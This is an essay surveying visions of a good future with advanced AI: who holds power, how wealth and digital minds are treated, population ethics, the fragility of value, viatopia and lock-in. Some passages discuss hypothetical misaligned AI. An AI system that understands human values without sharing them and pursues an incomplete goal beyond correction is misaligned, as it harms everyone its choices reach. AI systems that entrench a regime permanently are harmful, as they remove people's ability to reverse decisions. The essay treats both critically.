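Humans might do only a small part of the thinking in these worlds. Amodei's 2026 essay compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses, and in 2024 he expected such systems to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Together they would do between half a billion and five billion years of thinking every year, compared with eight billion for the world's eight billion people. Nobody knows whether AI systems have feelings or ever will. If they did, how people treated them could matter about as much as how people treat each other.

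*Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't discuss what people might owe to AI systems, even though Amodei imagines them running the economy. He sets aside the copying of human minds as something for later. Altman counts it as an advantage for human workers that people "don't care very much about machines", which would be disturbing if machines could suffer.

Drexler mostly avoids the problem of mistreating AI. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of his recent articles, treats intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" and describes AI that carries out structured tasks without pursuing goals of its own. There might then be nobody to mistreat, though a system without goals could conceivably still have experiences. Another forum post, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, points out that he says little about when people might still want agents, and companies are already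 selling them.

In one story in Bostrom's book about utopia, a rich man leaves his fortune to a room heater, and the trustees decide to give it a mind. Arena Magazine overlooks this story when it complains that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare in his utopia. Bostrom has also written separately about the moral status of digital minds. But the story is comic and involves only one heater, so it doesn't settle how a society should treat millions of artificial minds.

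Whether AI systems count as persons would affect who holds power. Aguirre wants mathematical proof that humans can always shut an AI system down. This is sensible if the system is a tool, but shutting it down might be murder if it is a person. If digital minds had the right to vote, someone could win an election by making enough copies of minds that support them.

The visions also conflict over what should stay reversible. Aguirre has the clearest answer, which is to wait, because people can still build superintelligence later but may be unable to get rid of it once they have. Altman expects society to make plenty of mistakes and learn from them, which assumes that it survives them. Amodei fears lock-in, where the world becomes practically impossible to change, in the form of a totalitarian state that nobody can escape. Yet he also wants a coalition of democracies to keep its lead. Citizens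 of those democracies could still vote out their governments, but people elsewhere would have no vote on the coalition's terms. In Naam's Plural world, no single authority could lock in the future for everyone, but nobody could recall a dangerous model that millions of people had downloaded.

Some other visions rely on a right to leave. Communities would live by their own ideals, and anyone who disliked their community could move to another. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that this would require an authority to stop communities from trapping their members, and that nobody could leave the reach of that authority.

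### How complete are these visions?

The table compares the answers in these works.

| | Who holds power | How people share wealth | What people do | How they treat digital minds | What they can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies, with limits on its use of AI at home | Progressive taxes and giving, then some new system | Relationships, hobbies and ambitious projects | No answer in the 2024 essay | Economic experiments; he wants democracy's lead to last |
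| Altman | Many people, companies and countries | Cheap AI, with other policies to follow | Family, creativity and new kinds of jobs | No answer | Most mistakes, he assumes |
| Bostrom | Assumes good government | Assumes plenty and good use of it | Pleasure, appreciation and chosen challenges | Mainly a subject for his other work | Starts after the main decisions |
| Drexler | Many actors, each able to defend itself | Everyone gains, though shares may stay unequal | No answer | Treats AI as a resource | No answer |
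| Aguirre | Humans, through public institutions and loyal assistants | Basic income or assets, payment for data and a public fund | Work that is hard to automate, with AI tools | No answer | The decision not to build superintelligence |
| Naam (Plural) | Billions of people with many AIs | No answer | No answer | No answer | Mistakes, through checks and balances |

MacAskill exaggerates when he says that almost no one has offered a positive vision, since he grants in his own notes that Amodei, Altman, Bostrom and Drexler have each offered part of one. His narrower complaint is that a richer and healthier version of today's world is "a far cry from a complete positive vision". The table supports this, as nobody in it answers all five questions and the column on digital minds is nearly empty. People can't fill the gaps just by combining the visions, because some of them conflict. Amodei's coalition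 needs the kind of dominance that Naam wants nobody to have, and Aguirre would forbid the superintelligence that Bostrom's utopia requires.

Some of the gaps are reasonable. Amodei says nobody can know which economic system will work without a lot of experimentation, and MacAskill himself distrusts detailed utopias, so he recommends aiming for a good intermediate state, or viatopia. The failure to explain how to reach a good future is harder to excuse. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most visions skip the dangerous period in which AI is already powerful but nobody has settled who controls it. Amodei and Aguirre do say what governments should do during that period, so people can test their proposals against events. Amodei has already revised his, and now wants to slow down the companies he once hoped would race ahead of the autocracies.

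## Why is a good outcome so hard to specify?

Even a vision that answered all five questions could be wrong about what is good, and the people living in that future might never notice. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill explore this possibility with a future they call common-sense utopia, which most people would be delighted to get. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and join whichever culture suits them. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

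Moorhouse and MacAskill think this world might still achieve only a small fraction of the value open to humanity. They measure value on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. They set every other score by comparing a guaranteed future with a gamble. For example, a future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A near-best future, or eutopia, scores at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future scores at least 0.5.

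If common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit this is unintuitive. They add that someone could think the gamble is better and still think it wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

### How many people should there be?

Everyone in a common-sense utopia could live around a single star, while humanity's descendants might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies. Whether staying that small would be a terrible waste depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes.

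On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On critical-level views, only wellbeing above some positive level adds value, and any shortfall below it subtracts. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 20 each. The totals, in billions, are:

| | 10 billion people at 100 | 100 billion people at 20 |
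|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Critical level of 15 | 850 | 500 |
| Critical level of 25 | 750 | −500 |

The larger population is twice as good as the smaller one on the total view, but on a critical-level view with the level set at 25, it is worse than having nobody at all. Variable-value views, which combine the total with the average, can favour either population.

All these views have unpleasant implications. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that on the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with superb lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion. A critical level avoids it, but implies that adding some lives that people are glad to have makes the world worse. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that every theory of population ethics violates at least one of a few conditions that nearly everyone finds obvious,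 so a future society can't expect to find a theory without drawbacks.

The length of lives raises a similar problem. A digital being might run happily for an hour, finish one task and stop. A civilisation of such beings could be very good on the total view but worse than nothing on a critical-level view, because an hour holds too little happiness to bring a life up to the critical level. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia would have no reason to worry about this, since they wouldn't miss people who had never existed.

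### What makes a life go well?

Philosophers have three main theories of wellbeing. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. According to preference-satisfaction theories, it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, are in themselves good for people. *Complexity of value*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, quotes a long list by the philosopher William Frankena that also includes power, self-expression, adventure and a good reputation.

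At present it rarely matters which theory is right. Curing a child of malaria ends her pain, gives her and her parents what they want, and lets her go back to school and her friends. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, that this agreement isn't surprising. Philosophers build their theories to fit the same familiar cases, much as many different curves can pass through the same few points. The curves *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) agree when *x* is 0, 1 or 2, but when *x* is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 730.

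A civilisation that could design minds would face choices far outside the familiar cases, and different theories of wellbeing would recommend very different futures. A hedonist might fill space with machines that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. Someone who wanted to satisfy preferences could build minds that want only for a lamp to stay lit, and then leave the lamp on. Someone who held an objective-list theory would want scholars, artists and friends, whom the hedonist would consider a waste of resources that could have supported more bliss. If people chose the wrong theory, they could lose almost everything of value while believing they had succeeded.

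People also might not be discontented enough to notice that an outcome was bad, because they could redesign their own desires, or their children's, until they were satisfied with very little.

### Digital beings and distant stars

Common-sense utopia includes little suffering among digital beings, but their lives could still be much worse than they might have been. Owning them like software may be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work. If switching one off counts as killing it, ordinary computer maintenance could kill enormous numbers of them.

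Giving digital minds the vote could also go wrong, even if nobody copied them to win an election. A digital population that started at ten million and doubled every year would outnumber ten billion humans within ten years. Someone who thinks human values are especially important might see this as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile, but it might look like ordinary democracy to people who think all minds count equally.

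Dividing space is just as contentious. If the first to arrive can keep what they find, a few people might end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive today got an equal share of the 10^22 or so stars within reach, each person would have more than a trillion, and many people would waste theirs or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists and some people who care most about preventing suffering would prefer to leave most of space empty. Mistakes could be permanent, because whoever settles a star system first may be able to defend it indefinitely.

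A civilisation could also use up its resources too fast because it cares less about later years. Suppose it discounts the future by 2% a year and every year is equally good. Everything that happens more than a thousand years from now would then count for less, in total, than the next three seconds.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on these questions, there is often no safe choice that would be excellent on every reasonable moral view. Leaving the stars alone, for example, would be ideal on some views and a catastrophic waste on others. They don't say which answers are right.

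### Multiplying instead of adding

One flaw could ruin a world with many good features. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest this is because the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, instead of their sum. A future full of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it would lack diversity.

Suppose the value of a future is the product of ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.8 on every factor has 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the possible value. To reach half, it would need about 0.93 on every factor, and to be near-best it would need about 0.99. A single very low score can do even more damage. In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only about 2% of the possible value.

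In their own version of the model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. With five factors, the average future has about 3% of the possible value. Three-quarters of futures have less than 3.4%, and only one in a thousand has more than about 48%.

They support the model with examples from individual lives. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression may have a life much closer to the average than to the best. They add that personal wealth seems to follow the same pattern. The depression example is persuasive, but the wealth example is weaker. Money is only a means to other things, so how people get rich is little evidence of how ultimate goods combine.

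The model can't be literally right for every good. If any factor is zero, so is the product, which means a hundred billion happy people with no diversity would be no better than extinction. Multiplication also fails when factors can be negative, because two bad factors would produce a good result. Some goods may add rather than multiply. If half the value came from the product and half from the average, ten factors at 80% would give about 45% instead of 11%.

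The factors may not be independent, either. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably also think carefully about population. If all five random factors always had the same score, the average value would rise from 3% to 17%, and the chance of achieving at least half the possible value would rise from less than one in a thousand to about 13%. The model is therefore a good reason to take single flaws seriously, but it doesn't reliably estimate how rare good futures are.

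### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that doesn't depend on the product model. They ask how common mostly-great futures would be if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. A moral view is fussy if it implies that such futures would be very rare, say below 1%, and easygoing if it implies that they would be common.

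The total view is fussy because value on it grows roughly in proportion to resources. A perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People would also have to use those resources in nearly the best way. If the best use of a star produces 100 times as much value as a merely good one, a civilisation that put every star to merely good use would achieve only 1% of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect the gaps are this large. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they doubt he meant it. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, but these human reports are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built.

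Many people find the total view fanatical. It implies that even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. An obvious way to avoid this is to cap how valuable a world can be.

But if the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, it makes almost no practical difference. Humanity's part is so small that value still grows in proportion to what humanity does, just as a short stretch of the Earth's curved surface looks flat.

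Suppose instead that the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and that *g* solar systems' worth of good things is worth 1 − 2^(−*g*). Common-sense utopia around one star then scores 0.5, and ten such systems score 0.999. This standard is easy to meet if only good things count, but bad things have to count too. If goods and bads follow separate curves of the same shape, one solar system's worth of bads subtracts 0.5. Even if every other star within reach were perfect, the future would be only just mostly great, and anything worse than one bad part in 10^22 would make it fall short. The same share of the world's wealth (about $400 trillion) would be four millionths of a cent.

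The alternative is to subtract bads from goods first and apply the limit to what is left. This view is easygoing, because a large civilisation could contain a lot of evil and still score close to 1. But it strangely implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by a million galaxies of joy, would be no better than extinction, and that adding one happy solar system would make that future mostly great. And if there is no limit on how bad a future can be, the view may favour extinction, because a small chance of something terrible can outweigh a large chance of something wonderful.

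These are serious problems for easygoing views, but the comparison includes only views that give every future an exact score. Many people would say that a galaxy of bliss and a modest human civilisation can't be compared that precisely. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave out views that reject such precision, and in the notes to *No Easy Eutopia* they call this "a very substantive assumption".

If we are unsure which view is right, we can't settle how good a future is just by averaging its scores across the views. Suppose common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones, and all three are equally likely to be correct. The average is 0.53, which just counts as mostly great. But averaging these scores treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view, and nobody has a good reason to assume that.

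The choice of method for combining different views can reverse a decision. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious plan, but a method that compares the views in pairs strongly favours the bold one.

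### What earlier utopias got wrong

People have been describing ideal societies for more than two thousand years, and later readers have often been appalled by them. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers secretly rig lotteries so that the best citizens have children together. Thomas More, who invented the word "utopia" in 1516, gave his island a six-hour working day and considerable religious freedom, but also slavery and the death penalty for discussing politics outside the official assemblies. Scholars still argue about how much of this he meant seriously. In H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905), the state decides who is fit to have children.

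The problem with the plans in these books is that carrying them out perfectly would have made things worse, not that they were impractical. Slavery is enough to spoil More's island for a modern reader, even if the working hours are attractive.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, savage punishments or something similar, and often not even the victims saw that these were wrong. They think the present is no exception. People raise tens of billions of animals a year in misery, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion each see a different catastrophe in the world today.

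A sceptic could reply that finding something repellent doesn't prove it wrong. Many people in 1516 would have been horrified by today's sexual freedom and lack of religion. But they and we can't both be right about everything, and neither would have been wise to decide the other's future. MacAskill distrusts detailed utopias partly because he hopes for much more moral progress.

### Leaving out one value

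Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly worry about people who remain in charge and choose badly. Yudkowsky's older worry was about machines. He argued in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) that an AI could have nearly all of humanity's values and still create a worthless future because it lacked one. Without boredom, for example, it might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values whose loss would do the most damage.

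The argument that a good outcome is hard to specify combines two claims. The first is that human values are too complex for any short set of rules to capture. The second is that they are fragile, so losing a small part of them can ruin the result. *Complexity of value* compares this fragility to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

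Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between health and friendship, and the true value is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. An equal split gives 50. If its designers mention only health, it puts all 100 units there, and the value is zero. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), found general conditions under which a goal that leaves out something valuable eventually makes things worse, however the AI pursues it. The main conditions are that resources are limited, the omitted good can fall very low, and further gains in the other goods become less valuable or take more resources.

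*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) argues that listing every value isn't enough if the designers get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose a unit of freedom is worth twice as much as a unit of comfort, but the AI values comfort twice as much as freedom. With 100 units to spend, it buys only comfort and achieves a value of 100. Buying only freedom would have achieved 200, and the AI's choice is the worst way to spend the full budget.

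Intelligence alone may not prevent such crude mistakes, because a machine can understand what people want without sharing their goals, as Yudkowsky realised when he gave up his early plans. Some critics think a truly intelligent machine wouldn't make them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an exchange about Bill Hibbard's proposal for an AI designed to maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky asked how it would measure its success, and imagined it mistaking pictures of smiling faces for happy people. Hibbard and others replied that this would hardly be a sign of intelligence.

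Language models have weakened part of Yudkowsky's case, because they have learned much about human values that nobody wrote down. The harder task is to make a model act on that knowledge in new situations, where alignment training often fails. The fragility of human values matters most if the AI pursues its goals to an extreme and nobody can correct it. If people could notice that life had become repetitive and change the system, leaving an aversion to boredom out of its goals would make life dull for a few years rather than ruin the whole future.

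### Wonderful futures with low scores

In an April 2026 online discussion, *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be bleak. It could be far better than anything people have ever known, with real joy, freedom and discoveries. He called the failure to appreciate this a "missing mood" in how he and MacAskill had framed the subject.

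The score also depends on things that make no difference to anyone's life. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view where value grows with resources, that discovery cut the score of common-sense utopia to less than a billionth of what it had been, even though its people would be just as happy.

The standard matters because people use it to set priorities. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that surviving futures would average 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2 percentage points of value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. But if surviving futures already averaged 90%, removing the risk would add 18 points and perfecting them only 8. MacAskill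 thinks improving surviving futures is harder than protecting survival, so he rates the two as roughly equal priorities despite the 36-fold difference in his example.

Someone with less demanding values could be much easier to satisfy. In the April 2026 discussion, Moorhouse described a view on which the future is great as long as your own "neck of the woods" is how you want it and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. Other people might also provide what you value without giving up much themselves. He thinks such views are less secure than they look but "not totally doomed". Other hopeful views rely on future people coming to value the right things, which is a separate question.

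A view centred on the wishes of people alive today is even easier to satisfy. Most people want health, security, freedom and good lives for their families, all of which common-sense utopia offers. On this view, a small population wouldn't be a failure, and nobody would need to settle distant galaxies. How people treat digital beings might still matter, because many people alive today would hate to see them suffer.

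But present wishes also conflict. In the same discussion, Moorhouse contrasted people who want the future to remain recognisably human with others who think a great future must have very different values and perhaps very different inhabitants. More wealth wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Everyone could have excellent health, but people of different religions couldn't all live in a world where everyone shares their faith.

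## Should we aim at a destination or at a good position to choose from?

People who want conflicting futures, and can't tell which is best, might do better not to pick one yet. A teenager with no idea what career she wants can still get a good education, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground before choosing a direction. MacAskill uses comparisons like these in his Forethought essay on viatopia, and thinks humanity should prepare for superintelligence the same way. Others would rather aim directly for an ideal society, fix the worst problems one at a time, or let many societies try different things. These approaches have different implications for how fast AI should advance.

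### Four kinds of aim

A fixed ideal gives the clearest guidance. Bostrom's solved world requires superintelligence, so anyone who wants to live there should want superintelligence as soon as it is safe enough, whereas Aguirre's world requires developers to stop short of building it. But the guidance is only as good as the ideal, and earlier ideals now look wrong. A fixed ideal also gives people a reason to race, since whoever gets superintelligence first may be able to impose their ideal on everyone else.

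In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal engineering", in which governments find the most urgent evils and fight them one by one instead of redesigning society around an ultimate good. A small reform does less damage if it fails, and people can see what went wrong because little else has changed. The writer Kevin Kelly later used the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better every year. MacAskill thinks this outlook is inadequate for superintelligence, because many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need a way to rank them. Someone solving problems one by one wouldn't know whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security. He compares the method to always stepping uphill, which takes a walker to the top of the nearest hill but not necessarily the highest one.

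MacAskill is a little unfair to Popper here. If the point of small steps is to learn from them, people need time to see the results of one step before taking the next, and an intelligence explosion would rule that out. Piecemeal engineering therefore favours a slow transition. It helps much less in deciding when the transition should start, because it gives no way to compare deaths happening now with a catastrophe that may never happen.

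Before he wrote about viatopia, MacAskill promoted the long reflection with Toby Ord. This would be a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best society would be before making irreversible choices. On the impersonal view, a few centuries of thought would be a tiny loss compared with the length of the future. On the person-affecting view, they would be a great loss if people had to go without better medicine in the meantime, but the reflection could start after AI has delivered the cures. MacAskill adds that it might not take much calendar time if superintelligent systems help. The long reflection is therefore a proposal to put off irreversible decisions, such as who gets the stars, and it leaves open when AI should arrive.

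The right to leave is central to the "meta-utopia" that Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a framework for many societies in which nobody can impose an ideal on anyone else. MacAskill has suggested a similar world, in which he hopes free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. But people often move for better pay or lower taxes, and a community could design digital members who never want to leave. Each community could decide for itself how quickly to adopt AI, as Amish congregations do with telephones. However, whatever authority protects the right to leave would have to set the pace of AI development for everyone, because one community's superintelligence might endanger all the others.

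### Half the value of the best future

Viatopia is broader than the long reflection. It covers any stage that puts society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A long reflection or Nozick's framework might each qualify. In a note to the essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. As in *No Easy Eutopia*, the best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile, here using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks the way a benevolent dictator took power spoils the resulting utopia can refuse to count it as near-best.

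With extinction at 0 and the best feasible outcome at 1, the definition sorts some examples like this:

| A society's prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia for certain, if that scores 0.3 | 0.30 | No |
| A 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction | 0.55 | Yes |
| A 95% chance of a future that scores 0.6 and a 5% chance of extinction | 0.57 | Yes |
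| An 80% chance of survival, with surviving futures averaging 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.08 | No |

The last row is roughly where MacAskill thinks we are, if the 80% chance of survival he uses as an illustration is right. He once thought that the future, given survival, would achieve less than 1% of its possible value, and has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, surviving futures would have to average 62.5% of their possible value for the world to reach the threshold for viatopia, so on these figures we are very far from it.

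The second row is odd, since few people would call a society with a 45% chance of extinction on track. MacAskill offers a different test for people who don't think value can be measured on a scale like this, under which a viatopia has a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The society in the second row would fail this test. The test is closer to what "on track" ordinarily means, and it gives much less support for taking large risks to reach a great outcome.

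### Do the ingredients fit together?

MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls the idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. For a whole society, he suggests material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, to help it choose its direction, a society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

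Some of these goods conflict. Technological ability brings new weapons along with new medicines. Stability conflicts with keeping options open, because a society that can resist a coup can also resist a reform it badly needs. Constitutions deal with a small version of this problem. Germany's forbids amendments that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy, permanently closing a few options to keep many others open. A viatopia could likewise fix the rules for changing course without deciding the course in advance.

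But rules can determine outcomes, as the problem of votes for digital minds shows. Keeping options open also means different things for different people. A ban on settling other stars would preserve that option for later generations but take it away from people alive today.

A list this broad also gives little guidance on hard decisions. Supporters of a six-month pause in AI development can cite it to argue that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and gives countries time to coordinate. Opponents can cite it to argue that a pause delays abundance and might let an authoritarian rival take the lead, which would leave fewer futures open. MacAskill's essay raises the choice between speeding up and slowing down but doesn't answer it. The list is more useful for ruling options out, since it counts strongly against giving one company unchecked power or signing a permanent treaty that divides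 up space. To apply it to the question of speed, people would still need to estimate how much each month of delay lowers the risk.

### Would reflection bring agreement?

A society in a good position might still choose badly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. If so, even a global dictator might bring about a mostly-great future, and a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such agreement is unlikely even in good conditions.

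People already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them and has to decide what to use them for. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction would leave them far apart.

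Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government pushed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A society could reach consensus the same way and wrongly take the agreement as a sign of wisdom.

The decline of slavery and the improvement in women's rights may be weaker evidence of improving values than they seem, because the victims of those wrongs could protest, strike and persuade. People still kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of those things. Digital servants might not protest either if their designers made them enjoy servitude.

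Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and simulate millions of years of reflection for each person, but people may not want to hear the results. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after endless reflection they would decide to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. Great wealth may not make people much more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes and give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

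Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, they would probably seem strange to most people, who might learn them and remain unmoved. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two hedonists would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If ten such questions matter, and two careful thinkers have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time.

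Both halves of the dilemma can be questioned. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics, despite its strangeness, because the evidence was good. If moral truths exist and the arguments for them are equally good, superintelligent teachers might persuade most people, and Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that agreement is more likely in that case. Exact agreement is essential only if nearly all the value depends on small details. On easygoing views, a society that agreed roughly about health, freedom and kindness could do very well.

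### Trade between people who disagree

People who never agree can still make deals. Suppose one group would be almost completely satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. The first group can give up all but one of the 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, and both groups get nearly everything they want. Similarly, a small minority that cares about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well, if doing so takes few resources.

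Trade can also help when both groups want as much as they can get, provided the same resources can serve both. If hedonists and admirers of wisdom each own half the universe and keep apart, each group gets 50% of what it wants. If they fill the universe with beings who are both blissful and wise, and each group thinks this is 80% as good as its ideal, each gets 80%. Two religions that worship different gods have no such compromise. Without one, supporters of a correct but demanding moral view might achieve only as much as their own resources allow.

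Threats could ruin all this. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover pays. On many views, a few threats carried out could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 20 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. If threats use 4% of all resources, the total falls from 100 to 96 − 80, or 16. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't studied threats deeply, despite their importance, and that researchers publish little about them because learning about them can make threats more likely.

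Trade also requires that people with the correct view have some bargaining power. If one person in a million would come to hold that view, there are about 8,000 such people alive today. A ruling group of 100 would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. Spreading power widely is therefore good insurance for people who don't know which view is correct.

The timing of a deal also matters. People who still need housing and medical care might sell their claim to distant galaxies for very little, but once they are enormously rich, they may want the galaxies too. This is a reason to bargain early, which conflicts with the advice to reflect first. Neither MacAskill's essay on viatopia nor *Convergence and Compromise* resolves this conflict.

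### Choices that could last forever

Most attempts to lock in a particular future have eventually failed, because dictators die, children reject their parents' beliefs, and empires lose wars. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change, so that choices made this century last as long as civilisation does.

A government could write down its constitution and train AI systems to enforce it. It could store many copies of these systems and compare them regularly to detect and repair any drift in their values. The enforcers wouldn't age, retire or change their minds. Rulers might not die either, if medicine or mind-copying keeps them going, and they could design the next generation of minds to approve of the government. If defenders can hold a star system against any attacker, outsiders couldn't overthrow the government.

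A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI enforcement cut the yearly chance to one in a million, the regime would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years.

No government could use today's AI to lock in an arrangement permanently, because developers can't reliably give a model values that hold up in new situations. Better alignment would remove that obstacle for good and bad rulers alike. Lock-in could therefore become possible around the same time as safe superintelligence, leaving little time to reflect. Any otherwise permanent arrangement made in that period would be better with an expiry date, so that people could reconsider it once they knew more.

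Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if most people would choose badly, an ordinary person who is sure of their own values could do more good by improving everyone's chances than by trying to seize power first. Someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold still has only a ten-millionth. The argument is less reassuring about someone who runs a leading AI company, because they start with a far larger share.

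### Who makes everyone wait?

One reader of MacAskill's essay objected to the word "we". If "we" could hold a productive discussion about where to go, the reader wrote, "we" would have held it already, so the hope of a useful consensus is itself utopian. But viatopia requires agreement only on the conditions for choosing a final goal, not on the goal itself, so the objection isn't decisive. People of hostile religions have lived under shared constitutions. Still, reaching that kind of agreement has sometimes taken centuries of war, and the United States and China haven't agreed on how fast to develop AI.

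A long reflection also requires restraining people who don't want to wait. Some will want to settle space, redesign their children or build a rival superintelligence, and one defector could make the reflection pointless. The economist Robin Hanson, who in 2021 called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea", objected that holding everyone back would require something close to a world government, which might decay or never give up power. People who benefit from the existing order could keep prolonging the reflection by arguing that humanity needs more time to think.

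A deadline would prevent endless delay but could force a decision before people were ready. Restricting only the irreversible actions seems better, because people could then keep experimenting with laws, art and ways of life. Enforcing those restrictions would still take an authority powerful enough to stop a spacecraft or shut down a secret data centre. Another reader suggested never choosing a final destination and always staying on track for something better. That avoids the danger of stopping too soon, but it means never fully committing the universe's resources to anything, which on the total view could waste much of their value.

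The same reader asked whether an aligned superintelligence wouldn't be much better than humans at answering these questions.

### Asking AI what people would want

Yudkowsky proposed a way for AI to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helpful friend would give Fred box B, because that is what he would ask for if he knew more. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

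The AI would have to be cautious, giving a wish less weight if the AI was unsure of its prediction, if a person's values conflicted, or if the wish was too far from people's current thinking for them to understand. Blocking an action would be easier than approving one, so a strong, clear objection from a minority could outweigh a weak majority preference. Yudkowsky hoped this design would keep programmers from locking in their own morals. Since everyone's wishes would count, people would also have less reason to fight over who wrote the program.

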